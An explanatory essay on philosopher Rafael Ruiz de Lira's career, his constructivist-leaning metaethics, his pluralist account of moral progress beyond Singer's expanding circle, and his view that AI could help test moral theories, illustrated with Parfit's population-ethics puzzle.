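# Rafael Ruiz de Lira on moral realism, moral progress and AI alignment

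## Who is Rafael Ruiz de Lira, and what has Ruiz written?

Rafael Ruiz de Lira, who publishes mostly as Rafael Ruiz, is a philosopher at the London School of Economics (LSE). He studies moral progress, including what it means for a society's morals to improve, what causes them to improve, and whether people can help that happen. His training is largely in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. He also has long-standing ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many people in that movement worry about artificial intelligence, and Ruiz has written about it too, though briefly and often in reply to someone else.

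Nearly all of Ruiz's work is about moral progress. His first thesis was on metaethics, but that is now a background topic. He returns to it whenever he has to explain what "progress" could mean if there are no moral facts to progress towards.

### From Montevideo to London

Ruiz studied philosophy at the University of the Republic in Montevideo, Uruguay, from March 2015 to September 2018. His undergraduate thesis, "The Epistemological Problems of Ethics", is sixty pages on current debates in metaethics, according to his CV, which LSE hosts. In 2018 he spent some months in Montevideo as an intern in UNESCO's programme for bioethics, humanities and philosophy.

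Ruiz then took two master's degrees. For the first, at King's College London (2019 to 2020), Ruiz wrote a thesis on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is correct. A Kantian may consider a lie a grave wrong where a utilitarian sees a small loss of welfare, and anyone who takes both theories seriously needs some exchange rate between the two verdicts. According to LSE's profile, *Rafael Ruiz de Lira Manzano*, the thesis was particularly concerned with such exchange rates. For the second degree, in political philosophy at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona (2020 to 2021), Ruiz wrote "Social Science and Moral Philosophy: Disagreement, Debunking, Calibration", on what psychology and anthropology imply about the reliability of moral intuitions.

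In July 2021 Ruiz founded Futurosophia, a Spanish-language organisation and website. It covered effective altruism, longtermism (the view that shaping the far future is among the most important things people can do now) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential). By his own account, the only one available, he hired, raised money and wrote for it until 2023.

Ruiz began his doctorate at LSE in September 2022. He held a Global Priorities Fellowship from the Forethought Foundation in Oxford in both 2022 and 2023, worth £5,000 each time, and he discloses this funding at the top of his research posts. His thesis is a monograph on what moral and social progress are, which mechanisms drive them, and how policy might promote them. He expected to finish in 2026. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), an LSE news item of 29 July about his work, still described him as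 a PhD student, and there is no public sign since then that he has completed the degree.

In *PhD on Moral Progress*, Ruiz (2023) says he likes what the philosopher Eric Schliesser calls synthetic philosophy, which combines several sciences to answer large questions about human nature. He also admits he is fond of theories of everything. He finds narrow puzzles boring, says he is bad at them, and doubts that they have much practical use. On which acts are right, he calls himself "a boring utilitarian", meaning that he thinks the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare and that he has little to add to Jeremy Bentham. Given these tastes, it is unsurprising that he appears not to have written a standalone defence of one metaethical position since his undergraduate thesis.

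### The writings in order

Leaving the three theses aside, the public record runs as follows.

- 2015 to 2018: four pieces in Spanish, whose titles translate as "Atheism for my mother" (2015), "New Animal Ethics: Strong Welfarism" (2016), "How to Teach Philosophy" (2017) and "The Refutation of Ethics through Biology" (2018). Ruiz had presented the last of these at a colloquium in Montevideo in October 2017.
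- 2023: the bibliography review *PhD on Moral Progress*, his first proper research post on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement.
- 8 February 2024: "Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions", the second part of the same series.
- 1 July 2024: an essay on LSE's website for general readers. There Ruiz de Lira (2024), in *Moral Progress*, traces how the idea went from a central commitment of the Enlightenment to an object of suspicion, and argues that a new theory of it is gaining ground.
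- 17 July 2026: his first paper in a major journal, "Beyond the Expanding Circle: Towards a Pluralist Account of Moral Progress", in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, summarised it the same day on The Moral Circle, his newsletter on the platform Substack, and another forum user, Vasco Grilo, copied the summary to the EA Forum on 14 August.
- By 29 July 2026: a Substack article with the title "Being 'Woke' is good, actually". LSE's *Rafael Ruiz* (2026) announced a podcast episode in which he discussed it alongside his work on moral progress.
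- Summer 2026: comments on the EA Forum about AI risk and the long-term future. Few of them carry a date. In one, Ruiz de Lira links to a post by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra from 30 August 2026, so that comment can't be earlier.

These items differ a good deal in how far readers can rely on them. The journal paper went through an academic journal's process and is about half of one thesis chapter. Ruiz expects to turn more chapters into papers later in 2026 or in 2027. The two long forum posts cover much more ground and contain most of what he has said publicly about metaethics since his student days, but he wrote both as progress reports. When the review appeared, he had three years of his doctorate left, and he warned readers that a substantial share of his opinions might change. Both posts are also more than two years older than the paper.

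The review is still the best single introduction to how he thinks. Ruiz had read over thirty books and a hundred articles on moral progress by then, and he rated the books from one to five stars, with reasons for and against each. He gave even Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle*, which he says revived the whole debate, three stars, because most of it is about E. O. Wilson's sociobiology and later writers have covered the subject better. A curator on the forum cited the post as an example for other early-career researchers.

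Ruiz has no known posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of the informal debate about AI alignment takes place, and none on the EA Forum or Substack that are mainly about moral realism or alignment. His known views on AI therefore come from passages in his posts on moral progress and from his comments. The comments range from long, careful ones to a few lines answering a stranger's question, and in one under the 2023 review he calls his answer the opinion of "a layman on AI". The blog and opinion pieces from his Futurosophia years might add something, since he lists the ethics of AI among their subjects, along with climate change, bioengineering and about six others.

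### "Torture is wrong"

Metaethics is the study of what sort of claim we make when we call an act wrong, whereas ordinary moral argument is about which acts are wrong. For example, nearly everybody agrees that torture is wrong, but metaethicists disagree about what sort of claim that is. The views below don't address whether governments should permit torture, and people who hold any of them can want it banned.

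A moral realist thinks the sentence states a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. Philosophers call such truths stance-independent. The EA Forum post *Debate*, by a writer who defends realism, illustrates the idea with the fact that the writer has arms, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Realists think the same is true of wrongness, so they would say that if everyone came to approve of torture, everyone would be mistaken.

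Moral anti-realism denies this, but its several forms have little else in common. Error theorists agree with realists that the sentence aims to report a fact. But they think there are no moral facts to report, so the sentence isn't true, much as "she is a witch" was untrue of every woman tried for witchcraft. They think "Torture is morally fine" is untrue for the same reason. Expressivists think the sentence voices opposition to torture rather than reporting a fact, so asking whether it matches the facts is a bit like asking whether a boo is accurate. Relativists think the sentence can be true, but only by the standards of some culture or person.

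Metaethical constructivism is harder to classify. It holds that moral truths depend on what agents would accept from some specified standpoint or by some specified procedure. In the best-known procedure, a thought experiment by John Rawls, people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which position in it they will occupy. Suppose that nobody who might turn out to be the prisoner would agree to a rule allowing torture. A constructivist who adopts this procedure would then say that "torture is wrong" is plainly true and that a torturer who disagrees is mistaken, but won't say that the wrongness already existed and the procedure merely detected it.

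Whether constructivism counts as moral realism depends on the definition, and writers on AI don't all use the same one. The post *Moral Realism and AI Alignment* starts from a loose definition, on which realism is roughly the view that moral claims can be true or false. Constructivists hold that view. Taken literally, the definition also covers error theorists, who think moral claims are false, so it is too broad. The stricter definition requires moral truths to hold whatever anyone thinks, which makes both constructivists and error theorists anti-realists. Ruiz's own usage is close to the stricter one. In the review he explains anti-realism as disbelief in mind-independent, "platonic" moral truths, though elsewhere in the same post he lists constructivism as a third position next to realism and anti-realism.

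A commenter on *Implications of Moral Realism on AI Safety* quotes the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 62% of the philosophers surveyed favoured moral realism and 26% favoured anti-realism. The commenter thinks realism has almost nothing going for it and reads the figures as evidence of problems in the field. The survey doesn't settle whether realism is true, but it does show that philosophers who lean anti-realist are a sizeable minority.

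Ruiz discussed the evolutionary debunking argument in his first thesis and returned to it in his third. The argument is roughly that natural selection did much to shape human moral attitudes, and that it favoured attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true. People who recoiled from torturing members of their own group presumably cooperated better than people who enjoyed it, which explains the recoil without appealing to moral facts. So the strength of our conviction that torture is wrong gives us little reason to think that the conviction tracks a stance-independent truth. The argument leaves realists without a good explanation of how anyone came to know moral facts, but it doesn't show that realism is false or that torture is permissible. It is less of a problem for constructivists, who think moral truth depends on human standpoints.

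Realists answer, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Morality Isn't Objective*, that evolution made humans clever, and clever humans then worked out the moral truths, just as they worked out truths of logic. Humans weren't selected for advanced mathematics either. But reasoning needs starting points, and in ethics these are usually intuitions about cases, which the debunker has called into question. How serious this is depends partly on what an intuition is. In one forum comment, Ruiz de Lira reproduces a passage from a master's thesis that sorts the options using terms from the philosopher Edouard Machery. Some philosophers treat intuitions as a matter of conceptual competence, others as snap judgements with a distinctive feel, and others as just the everyday application of concepts. Snap judgements look like the easiest target for the debunker, since selection could plausibly have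 produced quick reactions that aren't inferred from anything.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims they ought to pursue, or the aims their makers meant them to pursue. These aims can differ: an interrogation system that does exactly what a torturer wants is aligned in the second sense but not the first. Anyone who wants the first kind of alignment has to say where the "ought" comes from, and metaethics may matter to the answer. If moral realism is true, a sufficiently capable system might discover that torture is wrong in the way it discovers a theorem, and its designers might aim to build a system that looks for moral truths. If error theory is true, there are no moral truths to find, and the designers will have to work from what people care about. A constructivist would want the system to follow the right procedure, or to defer to people who do.

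Moral realism would not solve alignment by itself. A system could know that torture is wrong and, like some people, not be moved by it, so its designers would still have to make it care. *Moral Realism and AI Alignment* nonetheless recommends that realists pursue alignment research along realist lines. It argues that even people who reject realism should welcome the attempt, because it would help resolve the disagreements about realism that aren't really philosophical.

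## Is Ruiz a moral realist?

Ruiz is probably not a moral realist, if realism means that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. The only metaethical position he has publicly defended is constructivism, in his undergraduate thesis, and he doesn't call himself a realist in any of his known writings. But the evidence doesn't support a confident label either way, because the thesis is eight years old and since 2023 he has tried to write about moral progress without taking a side.

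### The record since 2018

According to the one sentence about it in Ruiz de Lira's CV, his undergraduate thesis covered the dispute between realists and anti-realists, discussed evolutionary debunking arguments, and defended constructivism. These topics fit together, since debunking arguments are a bigger problem for realists than for constructivists. Ruiz de Lira doesn't specify in the CV which standpoint or procedure he thought moral truth depends on, and constructivists disagree a lot about that.

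Also in 2018, FHCE, the humanities faculty of his university in Montevideo, published his article "The Refutation of Ethics through Biology". The title sounds sceptical about ethics, but it would also suit an attack on the supposed refutation, so it is only weak evidence of his view, though it does show an early interest in the subject.

In February 2020 Ruiz gave a seminar talk, "A Defense of the Experience Machine through Ideal Observer Theory", at King's College London. The experience machine is Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives users any experiences they like while they float in a tank, and many people say they would refuse to plug in. According to ideal observer theory, what is good depends on what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. This is close to constructivism, because in both a standpoint determines what is morally true. But a realist could still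 use an ideal observer to find out what is good, so the talk fits the thesis but doesn't confirm it.

The 2021 master's thesis is better evidence. Ruiz used findings from social psychology and evolutionary anthropology to strengthen two standard arguments against realism, the debunking argument and the argument from disagreement. According to the second, if there were moral facts that humans could discover, inquiry should have narrowed people's deep and persistent disagreements about morality. Realists reply that people also disagree about physics and God, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about them. But evidence about where moral intuitions come from makes the argument harder to dismiss. LSE says the thesis deals with how WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) shape moral intuitions. If upbringing explains why people in London and people in a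 farming village have different intuitions about a case, neither group can assume that its own intuitions are the accurate ones. Someone could accept all this and conclude only that intuitions deserve less trust, and the word "Calibration" in the thesis's title suggests that kind of conclusion.

By 2023 Ruiz's aim had changed. In *PhD on Moral Progress* he writes that he and others in the field "would like to claim" that a theory of moral progress is compatible with anti-realism. He also doesn't want to reduce progress to "just find moral truths and follow them". A realist could want both things, so neither statement implies that anti-realism is true. Ruiz has a practical reason to want a theory that anti-realists can accept. In his 2024 post *Seven Philosophical Takes and Opinions* he complains that standalone papers on moral progress are hard to write, because a reader can always avoid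 the debate by rejecting the whole idea on anti-realist grounds. He isn't alone in avoiding a commitment to realism, since the account of progress in *The dynamics of moral progress* doesn't presuppose it either.

Several asides in the 2024 post sound carefully neutral. Ruiz mentions that particular thinkers developed the concept of rights, then adds that they may have discovered rights rather than invented them. He writes that the Repugnant Conclusion (the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one) "might be true", then immediately rewords this for anti-realists, saying it might be the optimal decision in some sense. He also says we are probably committing moral atrocities that we haven't even considered. That sounds like realism, but a constructivist could say it too, meaning that people would condemn these acts if they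 reflected properly.

Ruiz doesn't use the argument from moral progress to moral realism. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, describes a dispute about this argument. Michael Huemer argues that cultures have converged on liberal values, and that this is evidence of objective moral progress and so of moral realism. Nathan Cofnas answers that the convergence is better explained by processes that don't track truth, such as self-interest. Ruiz credits most past improvement to economic and technological change, so he would have trouble using it as evidence that people were discovering moral facts. His more recent work adds little, and his summary of his 2026 paper doesn't mention realism.

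### Three kinds of sceptic

The fullest statement of Ruiz's metaethics is in the 2024 post, where he answers three kinds of people who reject moral progress.

The liberal sceptic agrees that a world with more respect for individual rights would be better, but denies that the world has moved in that direction. Ruiz thinks this sceptic has the facts wrong. He points to the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the decline of public torture, which most plausible moral theories count as improvements. He grants that the harm done to farmed animals is a serious problem for his view. Other liberal sceptics assume that anyone who believes in progress must also believe in steady improvement or iron laws of history, but Ruiz believes in neither.

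The illiberal sceptic is a conservative, a reactionary or a perfectionist. Perfectionists think that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them, and base their politics on this. Ruiz admits that he hasn't yet written much about why they are wrong. His short answer is that they go too far in imposing one view of the good life. He adds that nearly all English-language political philosophers in the tradition of Rawls agree, but here he is reporting a consensus more than giving an argument. Rejecting perfectionism doesn't make him an anti-realist, because someone can think that only enjoyment is good and that this is true whatever anyone believes.

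Ruiz's answer to the metaethical sceptic is the closest he comes to a metaethical argument in his known writings since he began his doctorate. This sceptic is an error theorist, a moral nihilist or an extreme relativist who doesn't want to accept any notion of moral progress.

### Progress without moral truth

Ruiz starts by claiming that progress is less suspect than moral truth, both in what it assumes about the world and in what it assumes people can know. He supports this by making progress relative to what the sceptic cares about. An error theorist thinks that no moral claim is true, but she still has concerns, and she very likely cares about people's welfare. Welfare isn't mysterious, since whether people are in pain is an ordinary fact. So Ruiz argues that if she cares about welfare, she should call a change that increases it moral progress.

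Ruiz lists the decline of foot binding among the clear improvements. For centuries many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet tightly enough to break the bones, and the daughters often lived with pain and walked badly for the rest of their lives. By the middle of the twentieth century the practice had nearly disappeared. The error theorist won't agree that foot binding was wrong, because she thinks nothing is. But she can agree that it hurt women and left them less able to walk, and that she minds both. She can also agree that foot binding caused less pain in the China of 1950 than in the China of 1850. By Ruiz's conditional, she should then call the change progress, and she can do so without accepting any moral facts.

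The conditional compares whole states of society. This matters because, while most families bound their daughters' feet, a family that refused might have ruined its daughter's chances of marrying. That girl could have ended up worse off, even though the end of the practice left girls in general much better off.

The "should" in the conditional can't be moral, because an error theorist would reject it along with every other moral claim. On the most charitable reading, it concerns consistency, meaning that someone who cares about welfare and is willing to use the word "progress" at all has no good reason not to use it here.

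Ruiz concedes that none of this answers an error theorist who wants more suffering and would call an increase in it progress, but he is content to leave that person out of his project. He also says that the view that creating pain is morally good seems implausible and needs an argument. This remark doesn't fit the rest of his reply. An error theorist who wants more suffering doesn't hold that view, because she thinks nothing is morally good. She only has a desire for suffering, and Ruiz didn't ask the benevolent error theorist to justify her desires.

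### What realists and anti-realists would say

The same issues came up on the EA Forum in June 2025, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog opened *Debate* by defending the claim that morality is objective, and dozens of users argued about it. No comment by Ruiz has turned up in that debate, nor has any exchange between him and anti-realists on his Substack.

Peter Wildeford defended a position much like Ruiz's conditional. He thinks that all reasons have the form "if you want this, do that", and that some wants, such as avoiding needless suffering, are so deep in human psychology that people don't notice the "if". On his view, whether an act is wrong has a definite answer only relative to a moral standard, such as utilitarianism.

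Richard Chappell, a realist philosopher, objected that once someone has fully specified the standard, only "concealed tautologies" remain. Applied to Ruiz, the objection is that "the end of foot binding was progress" means only that ending it raised welfare, so a traditionalist who regrets the change is not mistaken, because he is using a different standard. Chappell thinks the most important disagreements are about which standard is justified, and the conditional cannot express them.

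How much this matters depends on what Ruiz wants from his theory, and he seems to want a lot. He writes that a theory of progress is probably incomplete if it can't deliver judgements like "Nazi beliefs were morally bad". Under the conditional, people who care about everyone's welfare can condemn Nazism by their own standard, but they can't say that a committed Nazi was mistaken about anything except, perhaps, the facts.

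Two of Chappell's other examples concern subjects Ruiz has worked on. One is whether it would be wise to hedge between moral theories in case your own is wrong, the subject of Ruiz's first master's thesis. If no theory is correct, it is unclear what the hedger is unsure about. Wildeford answered that people can hedge by some higher-order standard of their own. The other example is whether plugging into the experience machine would be good for you. Wildeford suggested asking instead whether it would satisfy your values, or give you what an idealised version of yourself might want, which is close to the approach in Ruiz's 2020 talk. In both cases the anti-realist needs a standard that people can get wrong, which constructivism provides but the conditional by itself doesn't.

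Ruiz has more trouble answering people with ordinary views than answering someone who loves suffering. Neel Nanda, who doesn't think morality is objective, asked Chappell what he would say to someone who thinks that happiness is justified only if people have earned it, and that most people haven't. Plenty of people hold milder versions of that view. Nanda also pointed out that "suffering is bad" implies very little by itself, perhaps only that it is good to prevent suffering when doing so requires no sacrifice, and "everything has a cost". Parents who bound their daughters' feet presumably cared about their daughters' welfare, but also about chastity, status and custom. They meet Ruiz's condition of caring about welfare, but could still deny that the end of the practice was progress overall. To exclude them, Ruiz would have to change the condition to "if you care about welfare more than about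 whatever competes with it", which far fewer people meet.

An anti-realist can also accept the conditional and ask what the word "progress" adds. Lance Bush, who is more than 99% confident in anti-realism, made a similar complaint about realists who identify moral facts with facts about wellbeing. He said he already believed that some things increase wellbeing and others reduce it, and he couldn't see what practical difference it would make to call these facts moral. An error theorist could be glad that foot binding ended and see no point in calling its end moral progress. She doesn't need the phrase if it means only that welfare rose, and she rejects the claim if it means that the world became morally better. Hanno Sauer and colleagues (2021) observe in *Moral Progress: Recent Developments* that talk of moral progress makes sense only if some states can be morally better than others. So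 it isn't obvious that progress is a less suspect notion than moral truth, although few error theorists would have denied that welfare is.

Ruiz's best reply is probably that the label is useful. It groups the end of foot binding with the abolition of slavery and similar changes, so that people who care about welfare can study what caused them and try to bring about more. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the debate that widely shared values, such as caring about the flourishing of society, can support something like "locally-objective" moral conclusions. Nanda answered that "less controversial" is far from "objective". This doesn't undermine Ruiz's conditional, which was never meant to establish objectivity.

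Many anti-realists don't need the conditional. Chappell noted that most anti-realist specialists now favour some form of expressivism, and that they can sincerely say it is wrong to hit a baby with a hammer no matter what anyone thinks. For them the sentence expresses opposition to hitting babies, even in a world where everyone approves of it. They can likewise call the end of foot binding progress. Constructivists have a standard too, though Arruda (2016), in *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, argues that they must then explain moral progress. Ruiz's general claim that moral progress is compatible with anti-realism is therefore more defensible than his argument for it, which he aims at the anti-realists who are hardest to persuade.

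### Utilitarianism is a separate question

Ruiz's utilitarianism doesn't show that he is a moral realist, though he can make it sound like a discovery. He jokes that journals won't let him publish three lines announcing that the total utilitarian position is right, and that Bentham "figured it out". Utilitarianism is a view about what is good and which acts are right. Ruiz leans towards the total hedonistic version, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. Realism is the view that some such claims are true independently of what people think, and a utilitarian can accept or reject it.

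Participants in the 2025 debate agreed about what is good but not about whether it is objectively good. Chappell and Wildeford both prefer happiness to misery, but Chappell thinks that reason itself favours this preference, while Wildeford thinks that humans happen to share it. Aaron Bergman took a third position that he calls axiological realism. He thinks some states of the world are objectively better than others, but it doesn't follow that anyone must do anything about it. Ruiz hasn't adopted this view, though it might suit a theory of progress well, since such a theory needs a ranking of states of the world but not obligations. If he is still a constructivist, he can be a utilitarian by holding that people would choose to maximise total welfare from whichever standpoint fixes moral truth.

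## What is moral progress for Ruiz, and could AI advance it?

Ruiz sees moral progress as several kinds of improvement that no single formula covers. He expects AI to produce much of the next advance in moral theory. It is harder to show that such an advance would make the world better, and he has conceded part of that point.

### What the expanding circle leaves out

In his 2026 paper, Ruiz argues that the usual account of moral progress, Peter Singer's expanding circle, is too coarse about inclusion and misses many other kinds of progress. Singer's idea is that moral progress consists mainly of extending moral concern to more beings. People first cared about their family and tribe, and over time came to care about other nations, women, other races and sometimes animals. Ruiz accepts that this describes a great deal of history.

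The idea of a moral circle is too coarse because it merges two questions: which beings count at all, which Ruiz calls the circle's width, and how much their interests count, which he calls its depth. On Singer's view, which Ruiz calls a "Moral Cylinder", comparable interests get equal weight whoever has them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a "Moral Cone", on which everyone may count, but strangers count for less than family, and animals for less than people. Ruiz thinks most laypeople hold a view like Kagan's. As an invented example, Ana and Ben both think hens matter, but Ana gives a hen's pain the same weight as an equal pain in a child, while Ben gives it a thousandth of that weight. Their circles have the same members, but Ben would let nine hundred hens suffer to spare one child the same pain, while Ana wouldn't let even two hens suffer for that.

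Much of the progress in how societies treat women has been in depth. Societies gave women's interests too little weight, but hardly anyone treated women as having no moral standing, like a rock. Ruiz also thinks people have given negative weight to some beings, such as plagues of insects and enemy soldiers. Someone who gives locusts negative weight counts their deaths as a gain, whereas zero weight would mean not minding whether they die. Going from hatred to indifference would be an improvement, though it wouldn't bring any new being into the moral circle.

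These points count more against the metaphor than against Singer, who by Ruiz's own account already asks for full depth. They do count against anyone who measures progress by listing the groups that have gained some standing.

Ruiz considers his other criticism more damaging. Sometimes the moral circle ought to shrink, and he cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern for the idea that giving less weight to ancestors, sacred objects or the nation can be an improvement. Other progress changes which acts are considered wrong, rather than who counts morally, and can remove acts from the list as well as add them. People wrongly treated homosexuality and interracial relationships as moral offences, while until recently they often saw nothing morally at stake in casual sexual harassment, sweatshop labour or factory farming.

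Some of Ruiz's other examples of moral progress are intellectual, such as a better understanding of consent or a move from purely punitive justice towards justice that repairs harm. He also counts better methods of reflection, including wider democratic participation and small-scale "experiments in living" that test unusual arrangements before others adopt them. Another example is a society coming to care less about honour and purity and more about harm and freedom. When European courts stopped putting animals on trial, people had become clearer about who can be guilty, although the animals hadn't gained standing. Laws that protect whistleblowers count too, because they make decent conduct possible for people who aren't heroes. Ruiz also includes provisional protection for invertebrates and digital minds before anyone knows whether they have interests.

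A defender of the expanding circle could stretch the metaphor to fit these cases, but Ruiz replies with a dilemma. If "expanding the circle" means giving standing to beings that lacked it, the theory doesn't cover these cases. If the phrase covers every case, it is just another name for moral progress and doesn't explain what the cases have in common. He concludes that a theory of progress should be pluralist, with inclusion as one important kind of progress.

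But pluralists also have to say what makes all these changes progress. A utilitarian like Ruiz could say that they all raised welfare, but he wants a theory of progress that doesn't depend on one moral theory. In *PhD on Moral Progress* he said he had the basic idea for a "substantive normative conception" of progress, unlike any other author's, but hadn't finished refining it. His summary of the 2026 paper doesn't set one out.

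Pluralism about moral progress predates Ruiz's paper. Buchanan and Powell argued in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that there is more than one irreducible type. *Butchering Benevolence* (2019), published in the same journal as Ruiz's paper, also considered moral progress beyond the expanding circle. It recommended institutions that would make the limits of human psychology irrelevant, which is similar to Ruiz's point about heroes. Ruiz's paper probably differs most from this earlier work in distinguishing width from depth.

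### Better thinking and better conditions

In a 2024 EA Forum post, Ruiz sorts progress differently, by how it comes about. Moral progress in his narrow sense is deliberate improvement in moral thinking, such as the development of the concept of rights, usually by philosophers, journalists, policymakers and other intellectuals. Social progress is wide and unintended. If growing wealth makes a society less violent, or food is so plentiful that nobody has to decide who goes hungry, life has become morally better without anyone having a new moral idea.

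The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating moral progress* (2021) reports that some writers use "narrow moral progress" differently, to mean changes in people's moral attitudes. Ruiz distinguishes narrow from wide progress by its cause. If people become more tolerant because they have become richer, the change is narrow in those writers' sense but wide in his. Some reforms, such as anti-discrimination laws, don't fit either of his categories well, because legislators pass them deliberately but the moral thinking behind them may be decades old.

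Ruiz thinks social progress has done more good so far than moral progress, and that technologies have mattered more than ideologies. *The dynamics of moral progress* also identifies changes in socio-economic conditions, and in what people are in a position to know, as the main cause of moral progress. But it describes beliefs and institutions as deeply intertwined. If they are, it will often be hard to say how much of an improvement was moral and how much was social.

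Technology also gives people more power to do harm. A commenter on the 2024 post argued that humanity becomes more efficient at oppression as it gains power. Seventeenth-century Europe had the Glorious Revolution, but its growing capacities also made the transatlantic slave trade possible. The commenter thought people are probably doing worse than ever if animals are counted.

Ruiz largely accepted this objection, which he discusses in the post. He says humans kill 56 billion animals for food each year, and that the harm probably outweighs the good humans have done even if an animal counts for a thousandth as much as a person. At that rate, the animals killed each year count for as much as 56 million people, roughly the number who die each year from all causes. He admits he doesn't really have a counterargument. His one reservation is that people have always killed animals and haven't become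 crueller in their intentions. Technology has greatly amplified an old practice, so he calls the result social regress rather than moral regress in the narrow sense.

The label is fair, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. If most past improvement was social, a social loss on this scale counts against that improvement. By the reasoning Ruiz offers error theorists, someone who cares about the welfare of all sentient beings may have to call the last century a decline. Ruiz can still call many particular changes progress, but he can't easily say that the world as a whole has become morally better.

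### One simple argument

Ruiz's case for AI starts from his view that the arguments for abolition, women's rights, equal concern for foreigners, animal welfare and concern for future generations all had the same simple structure: we should treat A and B alike unless they differ in a morally relevant way, and they don't, so we should treat them alike. He jokingly contrasts this short argument with two hundred years of social struggle.

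If the reasoning was so easy, something else must have held people back. Ruiz thinks most people never seriously considered the position of slaves or women, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls an altruism failure. Dominant groups also benefited from the way things were. When critics challenged them, they claimed that the people below them were stupid or inferior, and people were slow to accept the evidence against this. After Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, Thomas Taylor mocked her with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which presented animal rights as an absurdity. Many people now take animal rights seriously.

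Ruiz thinks these were the easy gains and that they will run out. He predicts that ethics will then get subtler, and that only AI ethicists, or people and AIs working together, will be able to solve its dilemmas. An AI could go through a massive number of variations on a thought experiment in seconds and test whether judgements about them are consistent. It could also help with reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. He expects many of the resulting moral systems to look ridiculous. Some will be ridiculous, but others may only seem so because of our biology and upbringing.

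Some evidence suggests that this kind of work is still young. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, an essay from July 2026, reports that two thirds of the philosophical thought experiments on Wikipedia's list date from after 1900, and over half from 1960 or later. The count fits Ruiz's view, though Wikipedia's editors may just know recent examples better.

A commenter asked why moral philosophy should matter more in future than it has in the past. Ruiz answered that philosophers are now working on much harder cases, and that their theories are moving further from common sense. The commenter replied that solving these harder problems would also have to matter for practical progress. Simple arguments might still be enough, the commenter said, or broad social change might continue to cause most of the progress.

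Ruiz agreed, "at least until this point of time". But he thinks that once societies have made the easy social gains, such as abolition, universal suffrage and universal education, investing in moral philosophy will look better by comparison. He listed three problems that could matter a great deal, at least to utilitarians: whether to maximise total or average welfare, what we owe wild animals, and what moral status digital beings have. He guessed that people in 2100 might want to start acting on some of the answers.

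This reply works best for digital beings, since people may soon have to decide how many to create and how to treat them. It works less well as a general forecast, because easy gains remain. Factory farming may be bad enough to outweigh everything else on Ruiz's list, yet the argument against it is simple and has been widely available since Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. The main obstacles are still inattention and self-interest, which cleverer thought experiments won't remove.

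Even a correct answer might not change what people do. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) predicts that people probably wouldn't bring about the vast, barely happy population of the Repugnant Conclusion even if they learned that they ought to. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) argues that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. It examines the view, held by many researchers, that reasoning has driven progress by helping people notice and resolve moral inconsistencies. This is close to the job Ruiz has in mind for AI.

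### What consistency can't decide

Population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, is a good test of what an AI could contribute. The following illustration is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, not Ruiz's own. Suppose that a number can measure how well a life goes, and that any life above zero is worth living.

- In population A, ten people have a welfare of 10 each.
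- In A+, the same ten people still have 10, and there are ten extra people with 4 each.
- In B, the same twenty people as in A+ all have 8.

Many people would say that A+ is no worse than A, since the extra lives are worth living and the original ten people lose nothing. They would also say B is better than A+, because the same twenty people have more total welfare (160 against 140) and share it equally. But they would say B is worse than A, because everyone in B has only 8, compared with 10 in A.

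These judgements can't all be right if "better than" is transitive, meaning that whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the judgement that A+ is no worse than A.

A computer could find this conflict easily, and it could search thousands of other cases for conflicts that philosophers have missed. That would be useful, but consistency doesn't determine which judgement to drop. Several consistent theories give different answers. One of them is a critical-level theory, on which an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some set level. In the simplest version, each life adds its welfare minus that level. Here are the scores with a level of 7:

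| Theory | A | A+ | B | Judgement it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 | 140 | 160 | B is worse than A |
| Average welfare | 10 | 7 | 8 | A+ is no worse than A |
| Critical level of 7 | 30 | 0 | 20 | A+ is no worse than A |

Each theory has a drawback. The average theory implies that adding happy people can make the world worse just because others are happier still. The total theory leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. After twenty rounds of the steps from A to B, each doubling the population and setting everyone's welfare at 80% of the previous level, there are more than ten million people with a welfare of about 0.12 each. This population is about twelve thousand times as good as A under the total theory, but its score is about minus 72 million under the critical-level theory.

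Someone could also keep all three judgements and give up transitivity. Or they could deny that B is better than A+, because the original ten each lose 2. Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle the matter, since people who start with different convictions can each reach a coherent position. Ruiz, who leans towards the total theory, would presumably give up the judgement that B is worse than A. He has said that the hard part will be separating good moral theories from bad ones, and that he isn't sure whether AI or moral philosophers will do it.

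### Can AI tell good moral arguments from bad?

If someone writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. A computer could check the logic of Ruiz's equal-treatment argument too, and the argument would pass. But defenders of slavery mostly didn't dispute the logic. They claimed there were morally relevant differences, and a proof checker can't determine which differences are morally relevant.

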